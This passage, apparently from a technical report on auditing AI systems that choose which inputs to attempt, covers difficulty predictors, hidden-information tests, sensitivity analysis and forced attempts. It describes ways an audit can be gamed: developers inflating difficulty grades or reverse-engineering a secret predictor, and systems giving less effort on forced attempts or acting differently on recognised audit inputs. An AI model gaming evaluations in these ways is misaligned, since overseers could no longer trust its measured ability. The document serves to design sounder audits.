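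The same thing could happen in an AI audit if the selecting system, or its developer, assigns the hand-coded covariates. Suppose the auditor expects a 90% success rate on requests graded "routine" and 50% on those graded "complex". An ordinary system attempts the 500 easy billing requests and succeeds on 450. With correct grades, its excess is zero. If the system grades 100 of those requests as complex, its expected success rate falls from 90% to 82%, and its excess rises to 8 percentage points even though it still succeeds on the same 450 requests.

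These grades don't affect a predictor that reads the customer's original message, which is an advantage of raw inputs over hand-coded covariates. But the developer's software could make easy requests look hard if it rewrites or expands messages before the auditor saves them.

### Secrecy, retraining and rotation

Keeping the predictor secret makes its errors harder to find. In the billing example at 10% coverage, secrecy could cut the excess from 32 points to 12.8. But developers can't check or challenge their expected scores if the predictor is secret, and outside researchers can't look for its mistakes. Brown and colleagues knew enough about Medicare's formula to calculate people's risk scores themselves, and insurers could do the same.

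Keeping the predictor secret also becomes less effective as the auditor uses it. If the auditor reports an expected score for each request, a developer can use those scores to train a copy of the predictor. Even if the auditor reports only one adjusted score per audit, a developer can submit several versions of a system and compare their scores. With 500 attempted requests in each audit, the difference between two adjusted scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so a developer would usually notice a gap of 5 points or more. A developer could also train a separate predictor on public results from other AI systems, and it might make many of the same mistakes as the auditor's.

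Retraining the predictor can correct mistakes that systems have learned to exploit, but it can also make them worse. Medicare periodically updates its formula using the costs of people in the traditional programme. Brown and colleagues point out that if the cheapest patients with a disease have left for private plans, those who remain are more expensive than average. The update then raises the payment for that disease, which was already too high for the patients who left.

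An auditor would make the same mistake by training the predictor only on requests the selecting system declined. Suppose the system takes the 100 easy requests from the predictor's "hard" pile, and people attempt the other 400, which are all hard, and succeed on half. A predictor trained on their results would lower its estimate for that pile from 0.58 to 0.50, and the system's excess on the next batch would rise from 32 points to 40. To avoid this, the reference systems need to attempt a random sample of all requests, including those the selecting system took.

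Even with the right data, retraining costs money, and scores from before and after an update are not directly comparable. Those being audited may also adapt again. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* describes how Medicare's latest formula, phased in from 2024 to 2026, reclassified some commonly recorded diagnoses to make them harder to inflate. MedPAC estimates that the formula reduced risk-score inflation by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. But Brookings (2026) warns that if Medicare restricts diagnoses found only by reviewing old records, insurers may find other ways to report most of them.

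The auditor can also train several predictors and choose one at random after the system has decided which requests to attempt. Suppose a system has learned the errors of one predictor and attempts the 100 easy requests that this predictor rates as hard. The auditor scores it with another predictor that is also right 80% of the time but makes unrelated errors. This second predictor rates 80 of the 100 requests as easy, so the expected score is 0.772 and the excess falls from 32 points to 12.8. If the two predictors share some errors and the second rates half of the 100 requests as hard, the excess is 20 points. Predictors trained on the same reference results will probably share many errors, so the auditor should vary the reference systems and the type of model.

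Rotation can make comparisons unfair, because one developer may draw a predictor that happens to suit its system. The auditor can avoid this by scoring every system with all the predictors and averaging the results, but a developer can then train against the average. Even if the predictors share no errors, rotation leaves the 12.8 points that the system gains by knowing which requests are easy. To reduce that gain, the auditor needs a better predictor, higher coverage, or forced attempts on requests that the system would decline.

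## How can an auditor detect and limit what the predictor misses?

An auditor can detect residual selection by comparing inputs that the predictor rates as equally hard. If reference systems do better on those the selecting system attempted than on those it declined, its choices contain information that the predictor lacks. To limit the resulting error without guessing what that information is, the auditor needs forced attempts, which are randomly drawn inputs that the system isn't allowed to decline.

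### A test for hidden information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for a similar problem in medicine. An algorithm can use only the recorded facts about a patient, while a doctor can also talk to the patient. The test checks whether doctors' decisions contain useful information that no algorithm could get from the records.

Comparing the doctor's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't show whether the doctor uses information the algorithm lacks. In the researchers' simulated example, the outcome is the sum of a recorded factor, an unrecorded factor and random noise. The algorithm predicts from the exact value of the recorded factor. The expert predicts from both factors, but uses only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise. The expert's average squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, and the best linear rescaling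 of the expert's predictions lowers it only to 1.92. Yet the expert's predictions contain information about the unrecorded factor that the algorithm's don't.

The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the expert made about the other. Count the errors again.
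4. Repeat the third step many times, and find the share of shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the real decisions, breaking ties at random.

If the expert used only the recorded features, the two decisions in a pair are interchangeable, and the real decisions should do no better than shuffled ones. If the real decisions beat almost every shuffled version, the expert must have known something else. In the simulated example, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the expert's extra information in 94% of runs. When the researchers matched the pairs on both factors, leaving nothing to detect, the test gave a false alarm in 3% of runs.

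Alur and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms:

chance of a false alarm ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1 ÷ (K + 1)

Here α is the chosen significance level, L is the number of pairs and K is the number of shuffles. The remaining term, ε, measures the worst mismatch in any pair. Suppose one case in a pair got a "yes" and the other a "no". If the cases are identical and the expert has no extra information, each had a 50% chance of being the "yes". The term ε is the largest departure from 50% in any pair, so it is zero when the cases in every pair are identical. Small mismatches add up across pairs. With 100 pairs, 1,000 shuffles and an ε of only 0.1 percentage points, the limit rises from about 5% to 15%. In a simulation with 500 cases and three continuous features, using all 250 possible pairs produced a false alarm every time.

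The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted admission as the correct decision if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria.

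By this measure, the doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients and made the right decision for 55% of all patients. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 would have made the right decision for 60%. It would also have admitted 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

But the doctors still knew things that the score didn't include. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 pairs, both the outcomes and the doctors' decisions differed, so swapping the decisions would change the number of errors. The swap would have added errors in 42 of those pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had no extra information, the split should have been roughly even. They may, for example, have asked patients whether they took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and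 aren't part of the score.

### Testing a selecting system

In an audit, the choice to attempt an input corresponds to the doctor's decision, and a reference system's result to the patient's outcome. The auditor pairs each attempted input with a declined one of equal predicted difficulty, then has the reference system try both. This comparison doesn't require the selecting system's own results, which don't exist for the declined inputs.

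In the billing example, the predictor that is right 80% of the time puts 400 easy and 100 hard requests in its "easy" pile, and 100 easy and 400 hard requests in its "hard" pile. If the audited system attempts exactly the easy requests, the auditor can form 100 pairs within each pile, each with an attempted easy request and a declined hard one. An ordinary reference system will succeed on only the attempted request in about 90 of the 200 pairs (0.9 × 0.5 = 45%), and on only the declined one in about 10 (0.1 × 0.5 = 5%). If the audited system's choices added nothing to the prediction, the two counts would be about equal.

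An auditor can also use reference results to measure the predictor's error. On the attempted requests, the reference system succeeds 90% of the time and the predictor's average estimate is 77.2%, so the residual selection equals the 12.8-point gap. In a larger workload of the same kind, the auditor could run a reference system on 400 randomly chosen attempted requests, estimate this gap to within about 3 points, and subtract it from the adjusted excess.

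What the auditor matches on determines what the test can detect. Suppose the auditor pairs each attempted message with a skipped one that has the same text, such as "My bill is wrong again." If the reference systems, given everything the selecting system had, do better on the attempted messages, the difference must come from something outside the text, such as the customer's account history. Matching on the full text can't reveal that the selecting system judges difficulty from the text better than the predictor does, because the paired texts are identical.

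Matching on the prediction detects both kinds of advantage. In the earlier example of two products of fractions, the weaker model predicted the same difficulty for both because it didn't account for the cancellation in one of them. The auditor would pair them, find that the system attempted the one that cancels, and find that the reference systems do better on it. Alur and colleagues also tried this version, pairing patients by their total score instead of the nine facts behind it, and got a similar result. Swapping would have added errors in 36 of the 39 pairs where it made a difference.

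Matching requests on predicted difficulty is also much easier than matching them on text. Two long requests almost never have identical text, and Alur and colleagues warn that their method doesn't work well with inputs that have many features. Predicted difficulty is a single number, so close pairs are easy to find. The pairs still have to be very close, because a system that prefers easy inputs will more often attempt the slightly easier one in each pair, and the test would count this as evidence of hidden information.

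A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. In simulations where the recorded features were useless, 150 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right 60% of the time. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection. The test also can't detect a system that chooses by its own unusual strengths. For example, the reference systems would do worse on the requests the Portuguese specialist chose than on the ones it declined, even though those choices suited its own abilities very well.

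### How strong would a missed cue have to be?

When the test isn't possible, the auditor can calculate how strong a missed cue would have to be to produce the whole adjusted excess. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) illustrates it with a survey from Darfur, Sudan, where people injured in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace than others from the same village. Perhaps people in the village centre were more likely to be injured and already had different attitudes.

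Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the risk with a *robustness value*. If the missing factor explains the same share of the remaining variation in both injuries and attitudes, the robustness value is the share at which it would eliminate the whole estimated effect:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f is the estimate's t-value divided by the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom. The online tutorial *sensitivity analysis* reports a robustness value of 13.9% for the Darfur estimate. A factor that explained less than 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injuries and attitudes could not account for the effect. But a factor that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variation in injuries.

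For an audit, a similar calculation follows from the covariance formula given earlier:

largest excess from a missed cue = √(a × b) × e × √((1 − coverage) ÷ coverage)

Here a is the share of the variation in reference results that the cue explains after the prediction is taken into account, b is the share of the variation in the system's decisions that the cue explains, and e is the standard deviation of the gap between a result and its prediction. In the billing example, e is 0.44, coverage is 50% and the excess is 12.8 points, so √(a × b) must be at least 0.29. A cue that explained 29% of both would be enough.

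An AI system may well choose what to attempt by a fixed rule, so one cue can determine all its choices, whereas it would be strange if one hidden factor determined who was injured in a study of people. The auditor should therefore usually set b to 1. The cue then needs to explain only 8.4% of the remaining variation in results to produce the whole excess.

Someone still has to judge whether a cue of that strength is plausible. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing it with a recorded factor. In Darfur, attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so a researcher might argue that no missing factor could be as closely related to injury as gender was. This comparison can mislead an auditor if every recorded factor is much weaker than the system's actual cue. Here, the cue explains 13% of the remaining variation in results, and all 12.8 points of the excess come from selection. Suppose message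 length, the most useful recorded covariate, explains only 2%. A cue of the same strength as message length could add at most √0.02 × 0.44, or 6 points, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that at least half of the excess is real ability.

Cinelli and Hazlett also show that such informal comparisons can mislead even when the missing factor is unrelated to the recorded one, and they derive formal bounds to use instead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness when recorded and missing factors are correlated. These factors are almost always correlated in text, since long messages tend to contain more complaints and more ambiguity.

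These formulas assume linear regression. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the approach to machine-learning models and to many kinds of average, including the kind that a full-workload score represents. In their formula, the bias is the product of four terms:

- how much of the remaining variation in outcomes the missing factor explains
- how much it adds to the explanation of who gets selected
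- how closely the errors it causes in the two models are related
- a scale factor, which the researcher can calculate from the data

The scale factor shrinks as the recorded data explain more of the outcome, so a better difficulty predictor reduces the possible bias even if nobody identifies the missing cue. The third term matters because a missing cue can be strongly related to both selection and outcomes without causing any bias. For example, a system might favour the easiest and hardest requests and decline more of those in between. If the requests it attempts are as hard on average as the ones it declines, the errors cancel.

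The second term grows without bound as the missing cue comes closer to determining every decision, so this method gives no useful limit on the error in the full-workload score for a system that attempts only the easy requests.

### Refitting with stronger predictors

The auditor can also train a series of increasingly strong predictors and see whether the adjusted excess keeps changing. Similarly, economists often add control variables to a regression and, if the estimate barely changes, take this as a sign that no important variable is missing.

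*Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* (Oster, 2016) shows that an estimate can barely change when a control is added and still be badly biased. Suppose education has no effect on wages, but able people get more education and higher wages. Ability has two unrelated parts, and one varies much more than the other. If a researcher controls only for the part that varies less, the estimated effect of education hardly changes. Almost all of the bias remains, because the control explains very little of the variation in wages. Researchers therefore have to compare any change in the estimate with the increase in R squared.

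Building on a 2005 method by Altonji, Elder and Taber, Oster derives a correction from this comparison. In its simplest form, adapted to an audit, it is

corrected excess = E₂ − (E₁ − E₂) × (R²_max − R²₂) ÷ (R²₂ − R²₁)

E₁ and E₂ are the adjusted excess with the weaker and the stronger predictor, and R²₁ and R²₂ are the shares of variation in reference results that those predictors explain. R²_max is the share that a perfect difficulty predictor would explain. The correction assumes that the system's choices are related to the part of difficulty that the stronger predictor misses in the same way as they are related to the part it captures. Oster offers this form as an approximation and recommends a longer version for actual use.

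In the billing example, R squared is 0 for the category alone, 0.069 for the predictor that is right 80% of the time, and would be 0.190 for a perfect predictor. The table shows the correction applied to the three systems from the earlier comparison. All three have ordinary ability, so the correct answer for each is zero.

| Requests attempted | Excess with category | Excess with predictor | Corrected excess |
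|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the easy ones | 20.0 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 400 easy and 100 hard, with mistakes unrelated to the predictor's | 12.0 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Exactly the predictor's easy pile | 12.0 | 0 | −21.3 |

The correction works perfectly for the first two systems, but it makes the third, an ordinary system that selects only on what the predictor already captures, look much worse than average.

The result also depends heavily on R²_max. Altonji, Elder and Taber set it to 1, which would be far too high here because luck accounts for most of the variation in results. Oster suggests 1.3 times the R² already achieved, because about 90% of results from randomised studies would survive the correction at that value. For the first system in the table, this rule would reduce the excess only from 12.8 points to 10.6.

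An auditor can estimate R²_max more accurately than a rule of thumb does by having reference systems attempt each request twice. In the billing example, both attempts succeed on 53% of requests. If all requests were equally hard, both would succeed on 49% (0.7 × 0.7). The difference, 0.04, is the variance in true difficulty. Dividing it by the total variance of 0.21 gives the correct R²_max of 0.19.

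If the excess keeps falling as the predictors improve, the earlier ones missed something and the latest one may have too. But if it stops falling, the auditor can't conclude that nothing is missing. Suppose the predictors get better at estimating how difficulty grows with the length of a product of fractions, but none learns that products are easier when terms cancel. Their R squared rises, but if the system ignores length and attempts only products with terms that cancel, its excess stays at 20 points with every predictor. The correction would also leave it at 20 points, because the excess never changed. Oster notes that the bias can be large even when an estimate doesn't change at all as R squared rises.

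Researchers often overlook the change in R squared when they add controls. Only two of the 27 well-cited economics papers that Oster examined mentioned it, though all 27 relied on stable estimates. Of the 76 results she examined from those papers, 45 moved towards zero with added controls, and only 30% of those 45 would hold if the missing variables mattered as much as the recorded ones and both sets together explained the whole outcome.

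### From worst-case bounds to forced attempts

All of these methods rely on some judgement about the missing cue. For the full-workload score, the auditor can avoid that judgement by considering every possible result on the declined inputs. For a system that attempts half of its workload and succeeds on 90% of that half, this gives the range of 45% to 95% found earlier. The range is as wide as the share of inputs declined, so at 90% coverage it would be 10 points wide. If the auditor assumes that the system would do no better on declined inputs than on attempted ones, the upper limit in the first example falls from 95% to 90%.

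Forced attempts can replace this range with an estimate. Suppose the auditor draws 400 requests at random from a workload of 100,000 and requires the system to attempt all of them. The sample doesn't depend on the system's choices, so the average score on it is an unbiased estimate of the full-workload score, whatever cue the system normally uses to choose. The 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 400), or 4.9 percentage points, which reduces the original 50-point range to less than 10 points. Positivity also holds, because every request has the same chance of a forced attempt.

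If the auditor already has the system's results on the requests it chose to attempt, forcing attempts only on the declined requests is more efficient. Drawing all 400 from the declined half would estimate the score on that half to within 4.9 points, and the score on the full workload to within about 2.5 points, because the declined requests are only half of the workload.

### Using the predictor to reduce the margin

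A difficulty predictor is still useful once the auditor has forced attempts, and it no longer has to be right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine a small set of real results with a model's predictions for a much larger set. As *PERRY* (2025) describes it, the method averages the predictions over the large set, then uses the real results to correct their bias. For an audit:

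full-workload score ≈ average of m over all inputs + average of (y − m) over forced attempts

where m is the predicted chance of success and y is the system's result.

Suppose the predictor is too optimistic and predicts an average score of 78% for the whole workload. On the 400 forced inputs it predicts 79%, but the system scores 70%. The correction is −9 points, so the estimate is 78 − 9 = 69%. This is one point below the plain average of 70% because the 400 inputs are predicted to be slightly easier than the workload as a whole. Adding ten points to every prediction would raise both predicted averages equally, so the estimate would stay at 69%.

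The formula resembles the doubly robust estimator described earlier, but the auditor sets the chance of a forced attempt and so doesn't have to estimate it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model that makes the predictions. A poor predictor makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate.

The gain depends on how much of the variation in the system's results the predictor explains. If it explains 20%, the variance of y − m is 20% lower than the variance of y, and the margin falls from 4.9 points to 4.9 × √0.8, or about 4.4. Raising forced attempts from 400 to 500 would give the same improvement. For the billing questions, 20% is close to the most a predictor could achieve, because perfect knowledge of difficulty explains only 19%. A predictor that explained 8%, like the best entry in the medical exam competition,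 would reduce the margin only to 4.7 points.

Bad predictions can make the margin of error larger than it would be with the forced attempts alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions according to their accuracy.

The auditor may also want to train a predictor on the forced attempts themselves, since they are the only unselected record of the system's own successes. The auditor can't use the same results directly to correct that predictor, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. The auditor could train on half of the forced attempts and use the other half for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead rotates the data, so every result helps both to train models and to correct a model that didn't train on it. In its experiments, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than splitting the data in half.

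### Cost, legitimate refusals and effort

Forced attempts get expensive when the auditor needs a precise estimate. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many attempts. Without a predictor, a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400 attempts, and a margin of 1 point about 9,600. Running the system may be cheap, but someone also has to check the answers, and for legal advice or medical scans that could mean paying an expert for each one. The auditor should also draw new inputs for each audit, because a developer could train the system on the old ones.

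The auditor can run the attempts without affecting anyone. It can record the system's answer to a billing question without sending it to the customer, and can test a diagnostic system on old scans with known diagnoses. This is harder for systems that take actions, such as issuing refunds or changing files, because the auditor has to build a realistic copy of their environment.

A system should decline some inputs, such as a request for help with fraud or a multiple-choice question with no right option, and its score on them when forced to answer would be meaningless. The auditor needs to exclude these inputs by a written rule that doesn't depend on what the system declined. If the developer could decide afterwards which refusals were legitimate, it could exclude the hard inputs. When people disagree about whether the system should decline some inputs, the auditor can calculate the score twice,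 counting those inputs first as failures and then as successes. If they make up 5% of the sample, the two scores will be 5 points apart.

An auditor who uses forced attempts also assumes that the system tries as hard when it can't decline as it would if it had chosen to attempt the input. A system trained to decline hard requests may have had little practice answering them, or may give a brief, careless answer when forced to respond. A developer who expects the auditor to publish the gap between the selective and full-workload scores can instead make the system spend more computing time on forced attempts to narrow that gap. The auditor can set the same time and computing limits for forced and chosen attempts and, where possible, avoid telling the system which inputs are part of the audit.

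By forcing attempts on inputs drawn from the whole workload, rather than only on declined ones, the auditor can partly check whether forcing reduces effort. If the system normally attempts half of its requests, about 200 of the 400 forced ones will be requests it would have attempted anyway. It normally succeeds on 90% of such requests, so a forced score of 80% on those 200 would be well outside the margin of about 4 points and would show that forcing changes its performance. A forced score near 90% is reassuring about those requests, but the system may still make less effort on the ones it would have declined, where the auditor has no voluntary results to compare.
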